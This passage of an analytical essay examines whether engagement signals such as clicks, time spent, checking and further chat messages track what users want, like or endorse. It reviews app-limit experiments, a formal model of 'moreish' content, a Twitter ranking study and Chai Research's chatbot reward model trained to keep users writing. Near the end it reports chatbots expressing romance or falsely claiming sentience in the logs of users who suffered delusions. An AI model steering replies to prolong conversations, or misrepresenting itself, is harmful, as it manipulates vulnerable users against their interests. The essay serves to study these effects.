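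There is much better evidence on total time in an app, which is the sum of thousands of these small decisions to stay. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded what was on their phone's screen every five seconds. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

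Researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

Separately, the researchers gave 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks, and 78 per cent kept limits that constrained their use until the end. On average they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, so, like drinkers who take disulfiram, they valued a way to restrict their own choices.

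To estimate how much use people would not have chosen in advance, Allcott and colleagues assume that a person planning ahead values x hours of use at u(x), but at the moment of choice acts as if it were worth

u(x) + γx

where γ (gamma) is the strength of temptation. Past use also adds to a stock of habit, s, which makes further use more attractive:

next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

Here each period lasts three weeks, and ρ (rho), which they estimate at about 0.3, determines how much carries over.

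The payments show how sensitive people are to price. Since $2.50 an hour removed 56 minutes a day, removing a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour. The limits removed 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, the same effect as a charge of γ ≈ 2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 an hour. Giving in to temptation now also raises later use by strengthening the habit. With the estimated values, this roughly doubles the long-run effect, from 24 minutes a day to 48. From this, the researchers conclude that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use.

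The experiment supports the smaller number more directly. If the model were right about habit, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. However, they assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely, and most of their alternative calculations gave figures above 31 per cent. The surveys also guided people towards limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect the tool alone would have had less effect.

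Individuals also differ widely from the average. The paper estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 26 per cent of participants and more than 100 for 13 per cent. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts the less affected group at 22 per cent. It reports similar effects among participants under 30, but warns that feeds of short videos have become much more popular since 2020. Those feeds may be more tempting than anything in the experiment.

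The 31 per cent estimate is closer to a measure of endorsement, because it compares what people do with what they would have chosen beforehand. The experiment didn't measure how much of the time was due to wanting without liking. Someone who loves every clip but loses sleep watching them would set a limit too. By this comparison, people would have chosen about two-thirds of the logged time. In the survey before the experiment, 42 per cent expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones.

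There is some indirect evidence about liking. Participants paid to cut down used these apps almost an hour less a day, but their happiness and life satisfaction didn't change significantly. They reported better concentration and less distraction, which raised their overall well-being score by 0.09 standard deviations. They also gave up this time for only $2.50 an hour. So the minutes that were easiest to give up seem to have been worth little to them, though a log counts those minutes the same as ones they would have paid to keep. They may still have enjoyed those minutes and then found something equally pleasant to do instead.

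### A further message

A chatbot user who sends another message may have liked the last reply, but the message can just as easily be a complaint. This is true even though the user has already read the reply and so knows more than someone who clicks on a thumbnail before seeing the content.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to reset his router. If the reply gives the right instructions, he resets the router and closes the app. If it describes the wrong model, he writes three more messages to sort it out. Chai Research's simplest training label counts a reply as a success if the user sends anything afterwards, so the wrong answer would get a 1 and the right answer a 0, even though he would be more satisfied with the right one.

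He might also write again because the first answer was good and made him curious, because the job has several steps, or because he thinks it polite to say thank you. If the reply ends with a question, he may answer for the same reason people answer each other's questions. Some companion apps do something similar when a user says goodbye. Counting only longer conversations, as Chai also did, excludes some of these cases, such as a single "thanks". But it worsens the problem of repeated failures, because a confusing enough answer can keep someone writing for half an hour.

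How much these causes matter depends on what people use the chatbot for. Chai's users came to chat with characters, so presumably few of their further messages were attempts to fix a failed answer, and they often wanted a long conversation. For software that helps people write code or fill in tax forms, conversation length may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the user's wanting or liking.

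### Return visits and checking

Someone who returns to an app after a day away has usually had time to think about how the last visit went and decide whether to go back. A return visit may therefore reflect a more considered desire than a click does. For example, a student who is moving to Lisbon might open a language-learning app every Sunday as part of her plan to prepare.

But cues also reach people who are away from an app. Notifications are designed to do this, and the phone itself is a cue for anyone who uses it mainly to scroll. Someone who returns after four minutes has also hardly had time to reconsider. Returning every few minutes is a different behaviour from returning every month, even if a company counts both as retention.

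Researchers have compared wanting and liking directly for the more frequent kind of return. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, combined three online surveys of 358 young adults, mostly students at Durham University. Participants reported how long they spent on social media each day and how often they checked their main account, with answers ranging from every fifteen minutes to less than once a day. They also answered questions about problematic use, such as whether they had failed to cut down or checked while driving. In two of the surveys, 240 participants rated statements about wanting, such as having "a strong urge to check" on waking, and about liking, such as whether social media gave them pleasure. All 358 said how much the logos of social media platforms made them want to check. The correlations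 were:

| | Time spent | Frequency of checking | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Liking | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Response to logos | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Ihssen and Wadsley found that people who wanted social media more checked it more often, but how much they liked it was barely related to checking. Liking explained 0.9 per cent of the variation in checking, and wanting explained a further 32.5 per cent beyond what liking explained. For time spent, the figures were 1.8 and 10.9 per cent. Wanting and liking correlated at only 0.22, so participants weren't just reporting one general opinion of social media twice.

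This is the most direct support for the argument's third premise, but the wording of the questions probably exaggerates it. All four statements about wanting mention checking, and none mentions wanting to stay. People who report urges to check can be expected to report checking too, which may partly explain why wanting predicts checking better than it predicts time spent. The statements about liking are much more general, and include whether social media makes people happy and whether it makes them feel better about themselves. A student could enjoy nearly every clip and still disagree with both. A fairer test would ask people how strongly they wanted to open an app just before opening it, and how much they enjoyed it while using it.

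Ihssen and Wadsley suggest that repeated use may sensitise people to social media, as it does to drugs, but they surveyed each person only once, so they can't show that anyone's wanting grew.

*The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2022), a later study by the same researchers, measured people's automatic tendency to approach social media images and the urges they reported. Most users showed the automatic tendency, and it was not associated with more problematic use. Reported urges were associated with both problematic use and frequent checking. This complicates the comparison with addiction, because incentive salience doesn't have to be conscious and one might have expected the automatic tendency to be associated with problematic use too. Perhaps nearly everyone in this age group finds the images attractive, and the people with problems differ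 in how strong the pull becomes or how well they resist it.

### Habit

Much of this behaviour might be habit, which requires no wanting. The student opens the app without thinking while she waits for the kettle to boil, much as Guthrie lit a cigarette after his apple. She feels no urge and expects no pleasure. Habit would explain why Ihssen and Wadsley found almost no relationship between liking and checking. It could also explain some of their results on wanting, since a person who notices that she checks her phone every night may conclude that she needs to.

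*Digital Addiction* gives this view less support than it first seems to. In its model, removing habit formation would reduce use by 75 minutes a day, or nearly half. But economists use "habit" for any process by which using something now increases later demand for it. For example, someone who posts more this week gets more replies to read next week, and someone who explores YouTube finds channels worth following. Allcott and colleagues include learning, friendships, cues and automatic behaviour among the possible explanations, and their experiment can't separate them. They also stress that habit formation in this sense can be rational and may make people better off.

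Another of their results fits the psychological account better. The researchers told participants about the payments three weeks in advance. Participants correctly predicted that cutting down would make them use the apps less afterwards, so starting early would have made the later reductions easier. Yet their early reduction was only 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. They knew how their habits worked but behaved as if they weren't thinking about them, as one would expect if much of the behaviour is automatic. The same pattern could also arise if they found the apps hard to resist in the moment.

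Obstacles can help distinguish habit from wanting. Someone who opens an app by habit should mostly give up when it is blocked, whereas someone who craves it should look for a way round. In the experiment, participants could permanently switch off the limits, and only about 4 per cent did. This suggests that most people's use didn't come from a strong craving. The result isn't decisive, because participants had chosen their own limits and could pick up a laptop instead, and many could get extra time after a short delay. A study that counted how often people worked around their limits, and asked how strongly they wanted to, would be more informative.

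Which rival account is right matters less for endorsement than for liking. The student may be as unwilling to endorse an evening spent out of habit as one spent out of craving. But the remedy would differ, since moving an icon or turning off a notification might break a habit but do little about a craving.

### Which signals are closest to wanting?

Frequent checking is the strongest candidate for a measure of wanting. It usually comes before the reward, often follows a cue, and in the Durham surveys was strongly related to wanting and barely related to liking. But wanting and liking together explained only about a third of the differences between people in how often they checked. Habit, notifications, free time and inaccurate answers could account for much of the rest.

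Clicks are probably nearly as close to wanting, because they share the same timing, but neither the Durham surveys nor *Digital Addiction* recorded individual clicks, so their results can't be used to measure this. Time in an app is further from wanting. Wanting explained only about 11 per cent of the differences between people in time spent, after liking had explained about 2 per cent. Dwell time on a single item is harder to interpret than a daily total, because it can come entirely from a difficult sentence or a forgotten phone. A further message could mean almost anything unless we know what the user was trying to do. Returning after a long interval probably reflects the most considered desire, at least when no notification prompted it, though this too is an inference from when people decide.

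The premise is therefore fairly plausible about the difference between wanting and liking, at least for checking and clicks. It is weaker about the difference between wanting and endorsement, because people would have chosen most of their time on these apps in advance. But this is true only of their total time, not of the next minute. Someone who would choose 105 minutes a day and spends 153 is already past the amount she would have chosen. If a platform gets her to stay for ten more minutes without offering anything that would change her mind about the 105, she would have declined all ten beforehand, but the log records them as success.

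## What happens when a system maximises engagement

A platform that trains on such a log will show her more of whatever kept her there. The argument's fourth premise is that this moves the platform towards outputs that users want more than they like or endorse. Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model shows the conditions under which something like this happens to a well-meaning platform that can observe only how long users stay.

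### Chips and salad

A host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips can't tell whether his guest loves the chips or wishes he would move the bowl. If she had emptied a bowl of salad instead, he could safely refill it, because few people eat more salad than they mean to.

Kleinberg and colleagues explain the difference by dividing the guest's decisions between two parts of her, called system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and takes the next chip however many she has eaten. System 2 looks ahead and aims for a certain number of chips, which may be zero. The names come from psychology, but the model doesn't rely on any particular psychological theory.

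A platform can control what it serves much more precisely than a host can. Its engineers can choose among an enormous number of posts and videos, adjust the mix in small steps, and measure whether people stay longer after each step.

### From one clip to the next

Suppose the student watches a stream of clips. The model needs four numbers:

- v is the average value of a clip to system 2 while she is still interested.
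- W is the value of what she gives up to watch a clip, such as sleep.
- q is the probability, after each clip, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the probability that a clip appeals to system 1. When one does, she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, after the British word for food that makes people want another bite.

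Her visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested, so she would stay even if the clips did not appeal to system 1. She has a 1 − q chance of losing interest after each clip, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average. She gains v and loses W with each clip.

In the second phase she has had enough, and further clips are worth nothing to system 2. She leaves the first time a clip fails to appeal to system 1. With probability p, the last clip of the first phase leads her to watch one more, which leads to another with probability p, and so on. The average number of surplus clips is therefore p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Each of them costs her W and brings her nothing. Adding the two phases together gives

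expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The student can work this out before she opens the app. If her expected utility is negative, she does not open it, and both quantities are zero.

### The same session length, with and without benefit

Suppose each clip is worth 2 to the student while she is interested and her time is worth 1, so v = 2 and W = 1. The platform's engineers can change p and q:

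| p | q | Average session (clips) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

In the first four rows, the engineers make the clips more moreish without making them any better. Sessions become twice as long while the student's benefit falls to nothing. If p rises above 5/6, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops coming and the session length drops from 10 to 0. Engineers who raised p gradually would see longer and longer sessions until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who go "cold turkey" and announce that they are deleting their accounts, often after using them more than anyone else.

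They prove that if p is the only thing engineers can change, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility. As long as she still gets some utility from visiting, the engineers can keep her longer by raising p a little more.

In the last row, the student also watches ten clips on average, but she stays interested throughout and gains 10. The best and worst cases in the table therefore have the same average session length. The full spread of session lengths would distinguish them, because 10 per cent of her sessions would end after one clip in the best case and only about 3 per cent in the worst. But even the full spread doesn't always determine her utility. Swapping the values of p and q in the fourth row would change her utility from 0 to 2 without changing how likely each session length is.

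### When some extra pull helps

Content that appeals to system 1 may also be better. A science video with a lively opening is harder to leave than a dull one, and its viewers may learn more from it. In the third of their examples, Kleinberg and colleagues let the value of the content rise with its moreishness:

v = v₀ + αp

Here v₀ is the value of content with no moreishness, and α (alpha) is how much extra value comes with moreishness. Suppose v₀ = 2 and α = 0.8, with W = 1 and q = 0.8 as before. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 raises the value of each clip to 2.4. The student gains 7 while she is interested and loses 1 on surplus clips, so her utility rises from 5 to 6. Her sessions lengthen from 5 clips to 6, so over this range of p, longer sessions mean a happier user.

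As p rises beyond 0.5, the surplus clips reduce her utility by more than the better content adds. At 0.75 her utility is back to 5, though her sessions have grown to 8 clips. Engineers who maximise session length would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches between 13 and 14 clips and gains nothing.

Moreishness helps the student only if α exceeds W(1 − q), which is 0.2 in this example. When p rises slightly from zero, she loses W per unit of p in surplus clips and gains α per unit from each of the 1/(1 − q) clips she watches with interest. The paper's proposition about this case leaves out this condition and implies that some moreishness always helps, though the proof includes it.

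### A longer session without any impulse

Engagement and utility can diverge even without System 1. Suppose a man who never watches on impulse (p = 0) wants to learn how to fix a tap. A set of short, clear videos has v = 2 and q = 0.8, so he watches five on average and gains 5. A padded series has v = 1.3 and q = 0.9, because each part leaves more still to learn. He watches ten parts on average and gains only 3. Engineers who maximise session length would give him the padded series. The chatbot that gave wrong instructions for the router kept its user writing in much the same way.

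Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it either is more moreish or holds her interest for longer but gives her less value per item. Only moreishness resembles a craving, so a finding that engagement ranking makes people worse off does not by itself show that it favours cravings.

They also describe when engagement is a safe guide. If no content is very moreish and all content has about the same value, the content that people watch longest will be close to the best for them. For example, if every clip is worth 2 and p never exceeds 0.1, the user loses at most about 0.22 when the system maximises engagement, compared with 5 in the table above.

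So the model supports the fourth premise only for platforms whose engineers can lengthen sessions more by making content more moreish than by making it better. Where the reverse is true, maximising engagement helps the user. The mathematics doesn't show which case is more common.

### Breaks and thumbnails

A platform's engineers can learn about p by changing the design, for example by suggesting breaks. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low value and low moreishness that hardly satisfies anyone's interest. Suppose one item in ten becomes a break with no value and no moreishness, which leaves the user's interest as it was. When p = 0.8, the breaks raise the student's utility from 1 to about 1.9 and shorten her sessions from 9 items to about 8. When p = 0, they lower her utility from 5 to about 4.4, because they only interrupt her. So if many people leave at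 a break, the content around it was probably moreish.

In another version of the model, the user chooses from several thumbnails. She chooses impulsively if any of them appeals to system 1, regardless of the content she has just finished. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, she chooses impulsively 10 per cent of the time from a page with one thumbnail and 65 per cent of the time from a page with ten. A longer menu also gives system 2 something better to choose. In most of the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues plot, maximising engagement leads to a longer menu than is best for the user, but they also construct a case in which a longer menu makes her better off and shortens her visit.

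The version with thumbnails is closer to Berridge and Robinson's theory, because a thumbnail is a cue that the user responds to before she can enjoy anything.

### What the model assumes about people

"Utility" in this model means what system 2 gains. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2 has the person's actual preferences, and they treat system 1 as an obstacle to satisfying them. If the student loved every clip until half past twelve but had meant to stop at ten past eleven, the clips she watched after that add nothing to her utility. A hedonist would object that she enjoyed them. Under this model, Emily's resolve to stay in her chemistry programme would also count over her impulse to leave, though Arpaly thinks the impulse was more rational. The results therefore show that engagement can diverge from what a person wants when she looks ahead. They show that it diverges from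 what is good for her only if her forward-looking preferences are the ones that count.

In the model, p is the probability that something keeps her watching without a decision, which is not the same as incentive salience. Wanting, habit or suspense could keep her watching, and so could enjoyment, since nothing in the model prevents system 1 from liking what it pursues. Autoplay raises p without changing the clips. The model fits a smoker who enjoys every cigarette but wishes she didn't smoke just as well as it fits a sensitised addict. It therefore covers wanting and endorsement but has no separate quantity for liking.

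The user also never changes. If p is 0.5 on her first evening, the same content still has p = 0.5 on her hundredth, so incentive sensitisation can't occur. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness lacks some features of addiction. Formal models of addictive substances include the effect of past use on later desire, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work. The platform in their model can find pulls that people already have, but can't strengthen them.

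The model is also rather optimistic because it assumes that the user predicts her own impulses correctly, so she never uses a platform that makes her worse off on average. Real users may be less accurate. Suppose the student believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, with the other numbers as before. She expects to gain 4 from each visit, so she keeps coming, but she loses 4 on average and stays for 14 clips. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that even a user with accurate judgement may start watching without having decided to visit, because friends can share a platform's videos on other sites.

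### Steering a feed by refusing

Instead of staying away from a feed she dislikes, a user can skip some items and hope that the feed improves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models this by dividing the decisions differently, so that system 2 decides whether to start each recommended item and system 1 determines how long she continues. The algorithm chooses items to maximise the total time she spends, and it estimates what kind of user she is from the items she accepts.

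Suppose the listener at work, who wants calm music but gets songs by her favourite singer, listens for forty minutes when she accepts the singer and twenty when she accepts calm music. If she accepts whatever comes, the algorithm will always recommend the singer. If she accepts the singer less than half the time, each recommendation of the singer produces under twenty minutes on average, and calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm. But to get calm music, she has to turn down songs she would prefer to silence.

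Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much she cares about later recommendations. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, and each recommendation matters δ (delta) times as much to her as the one before, where δ is below 1. If she always accepts the singer, she gets a total of 8/(1 − δ). If one refusal is enough to show what she wants, refusing gets her nothing now and 10 each time afterwards, for a total of 10δ/(1 − δ). Refusing is better if δ is above 0.8.

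The paper expresses this as a minimum horizon, the number of recommendations over which she has to plan:

1/(1 − δ) > r_b/(r_b − r_a)

where r_b is the value of what she prefers and r_a the value of what tempts her. Here the horizon has to exceed 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations. If the singer were worth 9, it would have to exceed 10, because refusing would cost more and gain less. A listener who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer every time, and what she loses by this keeps growing the longer she uses the service.

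Other people's behaviour affects how hard this is. The algorithm starts with an estimate based on everyone who uses the service. If enough users want calm music and would refuse the singer, it recommends calm music from the start, and they never have to refuse anything. If most users love the singer, someone with a less common preference has to make the effort to show it.

A button for showing disinterest would reduce what she loses by communicating her preference, even if pressing it were slightly annoying. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 1. She can then press it and still accept the singer a little less than half the time, so she doesn't have to give up all the music while the algorithm learns what she wants. With the numbers above, the minimum horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

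The same model could apply to a therapy chatbot that constantly validates its user. The user may talk for longer but make slower progress, and she would have to decline some conversations to get more challenging help.

This is a theoretical result, and its assumptions favour the user. It assumes that she knows what each item is worth to her, that the algorithm accurately models how each kind of user behaves, and that she can refuse any item if she decides to. The last is the hardest to reconcile with a disowned craving, and on a feed with autoplay she may not get the chance to decide. The people with the strongest reason to steer a feed by refusing items may be the least able to do it.

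### Testing a real feed

To find out what engagement ranking promotes in practice, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users about the posts it selected (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American users in February 2023, when Twitter's ranking depended on predictions of behaviour such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

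Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Some repeated the procedure on later days, so the study has 1,730 sets of answers.

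The chronological feed is the baseline because it reflects whom people have chosen to follow. Without it, an angry feed could mean that the user follows angry people. Researchers have made this kind of mistake about YouTube. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, after many researchers had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

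The most relevant question was whether participants wanted to be shown tweets like this one when they used Twitter. They could answer yes, no or indifferent. This asks for a considered desire, and it is closer to endorsement than to wanting. The answers were:

| | Chronological feed | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets, wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets, unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets, wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
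| Political tweets, unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Overall, people preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected to those in the chronological feed. The difference was very small (0.06 standard deviations) but statistically significant (p = 0.022). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, so Twitter's ranking must have done a little better on non-political tweets.

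Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking serves what people do better than what they say they want. This seems right, but across all tweets, the engagement signal seems to barely distinguish what people want to see from what they don't. A general bias towards things people reject should have raised the overall share of unwanted tweets, and that share didn't rise. Among political tweets there does seem to be a bias, since about one in five was unwanted with engagement ranking, compared with one in six in the chronological feed.

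### Angrier and slightly happier

Participants judged that 62 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, the engagement feed was more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Its tweets also made participants feel worse about those opponents. Because readers might misjudge an author's mood or politics, the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, label the tweets. The results were similar.

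The engagement feed made readers angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations), sadder (0.09) and more anxious (0.12), but also happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and to reduce the unpleasant emotions, since platforms test their rankings partly by whether users come back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data didn't support.

The increase in happiness is some evidence against the claim that engagement ranking finds things people pursue without liking, because how happy a tweet made someone is the study's nearest measure of liking. The results for political tweets fit the claim somewhat better, since happiness didn't change significantly while anger rose by 0.37 standard deviations. But anger doesn't rule out liking, because some people enjoy being angry at their opponents, and others are glad to have read an upsetting tweet about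 something that matters to them.

### A feed ranked by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by participants' own answers. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, they selected the ten that person most wanted to see. People approved of these tweets more because the researchers had chosen them for that reason. The tweets were also less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier.

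But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When people say what they want to see, they may choose posts they agree with. Agan and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement favoured people's own groups, and ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may hold political loyalties more deliberately than racial or religious ones. If so, users endorse some of the bias in their feeds.

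The reduced contact with opponents might also reflect the small pool of tweets. Some people might welcome polite tweets from the other side, but there may have been few of these among the twenty, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Many tweets were tied in the simulation because participants had only three possible answers, so the researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. Hostility then fell to 0.25 standard deviations below its level in the chronological feed, people approved of the selection just as much, and they no longer saw extra tweets from their own side.

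Northwestern University (2026) reports on a more recent, longer experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. Over two months and about 20 million posts, the third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

### How far the Twitter results go

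Engagement ranking may not explain all of the difference between Twitter's two feeds. Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared 1,387 times in participants' engagement feeds, about 8 per cent of all the tweets shown there, and 151 times in their chronological feeds. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was correct, some of what participants disliked may have appeared because of the owner's decision rather than a prediction that they would click on it.

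The chronological feed is also a low standard for comparison. It fills with tweets from accounts that post constantly, and news agencies and shopping deals were among its most common contents. A ranking that is no better at avoiding unwanted tweets isn't especially good, given that it can choose from a much larger stock. In the simulation, asking people about twenty tweets produced a much better set of ten.

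The study didn't record which tweets participants clicked or lingered on, so it can't show that the people who rejected a political tweet would have been drawn to it. They might have stared at it and wished they hadn't, which would be a disowned craving or something close to one, or Twitter might have predicted their behaviour badly and they would have scrolled past. Popularity might also have skewed the ranking, since the median tweet in the engagement feed had 744 likes, compared with 39 in the chronological feed. Much of that engagement came from other people, who may have had different tastes. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they judged each tweet separately, which people don't do while scrolling.

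The comparison covers only one moment, after the ranking had been running for years. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, and authors may learn to write the kind of tweet it promotes. Both would bring some of the ranking's influence into the chronological feed, so the difference between the two feeds would understate its total effect.

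## Chatbots trained to keep the conversation going

Twitter used predictions about what people would do to choose which existing posts to show them. A chatbot company can use the same kind of prediction to choose what its chatbot writes next. Chai Research's 2023 paper is the clearest documented case, because the company explained how it turned continued conversation into a training label and reported what happened when it tried this on its users. The chatbot was GPT-J, which is tiny by current standards, so the paper describes an early form of the practice.

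### From a conversation to a score

Irvine and colleagues first trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. They then labelled each stored reply 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it and 0 otherwise, so the last K replies in each conversation got a 0.

Suppose the chatbot replies six times and the user stops writing after the sixth. If K is 2, the first four replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Irvine and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for K, and found that 2 worked better than 1 but higher values didn't help.

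The reward model was usually a version of GPT-2, an even smaller language model, and its score was the estimated probability of a 1. In a made-up example, a woman writes that she is tired after a bad day at work. The chatbot drafts four replies. The reward model gives 0.71 to a suggestion that she get some sleep, 0.80 to a few words of sympathy, 0.88 to a question about her boss and 0.93 to "There's something I've never told you." The app sends her the last reply because it has the highest score.

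This procedure leaves the chatbot unchanged, since the reward model only chooses among its drafts. Irvine and colleagues describe it as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which would adjust the chatbot to write high-scoring replies.

If the woman says good night, reads "Sleep well" and closes the app, the label for "Sleep well" is 0 because it was the last reply, however much she liked the conversation. A reply that got her to write twice more would be labeled 1. A reward model trained on such labels will tend to give low scores to replies that let people end the conversation.

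### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without a reward model. It tracked both groups for at least twelve hours to compare conversation lengths. It followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days to compare retention (how many users came back).

Conversations got longer when the reward model was trained on more data. Irvine and colleagues used between 62,000 and 24 million labelled replies, and each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length. The gains hadn't levelled off, so a company with more data could expect even longer conversations. A tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only about 5 points. With 24 million replies, conversations were about 50 per cent longer than without a reward model, though about 14 points of this came from giving the reward model more of the conversation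 as input.

Irvine and colleagues say in their abstract that conversations grew by up to 70 per cent in length, and that this translates into a gain in retention of more than 30 per cent. The experiments don't support this. The largest gain in length they attribute to a reward model alone is 51 per cent. Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14 per cent. Combining the two would give about 71 per cent, but they don't report testing the combination. The paper is also unfinished in places, with an "X" where some figures should be.

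The gain in retention comes from a different experiment, which compared three labels over thirty days. One recorded whether the user continued the conversation. Another recorded whether the user accepted the reply, as opposed to pressing the button for a new one. The third required both. The changes, compared with using no reward model, were:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention at day 30 |
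|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have come back on day 30, a 30 per cent gain means 13 did.

The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Predicting whether users would accept a reply barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. If people came back mainly because their conversations had been long, the order would be reversed. Continuation is therefore a rather poor guide even to retention, which Irvine and colleagues describe as Chai's commercial aim.

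Training on the continuation label still brought back more users than using no reward model, and it reduced requests for a new reply about as much as training on the label designed for that purpose. So the replies that kept people writing were also ones they tended to reject less.

### Were the longer conversations more enjoyable?

Irvine and colleagues assumed that long conversations are enjoyable but didn't ask users whether they were. Some of their results show that length depends on things other than enjoyment. Delaying every reply by one second made conversations 3 per cent shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6 per cent shorter. Users who didn't pay could send only 70 messages a day, and many conversations ended at that limit. If a user reached it in the middle of a gripping story, the last replies would have received a 0.

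Irvine and colleagues averaged only conversations with up to 100 messages. This was sensible, because a few very long conversations can change an average a great deal. On one day in October 2022, half of the 531,000 conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 per cent, or about 6,400, had more than 500. But if some users craved the chatbot, their conversations were probably among those left out.

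The star rating is the closest thing in the paper to a measure of liking. The app asked users to rate about 5 per cent of replies from one to four stars, and 84 per cent of the ratings were four stars. Irvine and colleagues trained separate reward models to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars, at least three, or all four. The first two models lengthened conversations by 8.7 and 9.8 per cent. The four-star model lengthened them by only 1.2 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, so it may have had no effect.

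Choosing the replies that users were likeliest to give top marks didn't noticeably lengthen conversations, as it should have if enjoyment were what kept people writing. The lack of variation in the ratings doesn't seem to explain this, because the two-star label varied even less, with over 98 per cent of ratings meeting it, and it did better. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. The results also suggest that the replies people rate highest aren't especially the ones that keep them talking.

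However, this comparison can't show that star ratings make a worse chatbot, because Irvine and colleagues judged the rating-based models only by conversation length, which the continuation label was designed to increase. They don't report whether these models improved users' ratings or brought more people back. Ratings and other forms of approval have their own problems, but conversation length reveals little about them.

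### Romance in very long conversations

Irvine and colleagues didn't report what the winning replies contained. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the content of 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. All the users' logs showed delusional thinking, such as a belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or woken a sentient machine. One of the users died by suicide.

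Moore and colleagues developed 28 codes for what a message might contain and had Google's Gemini model apply them. On a sample that people also coded, Gemini's codes matched the human majority's 78 per cent of the time. For each code, they estimated how many messages remained in the conversation after a message with that code, compared with one without it. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50 per cent longer.

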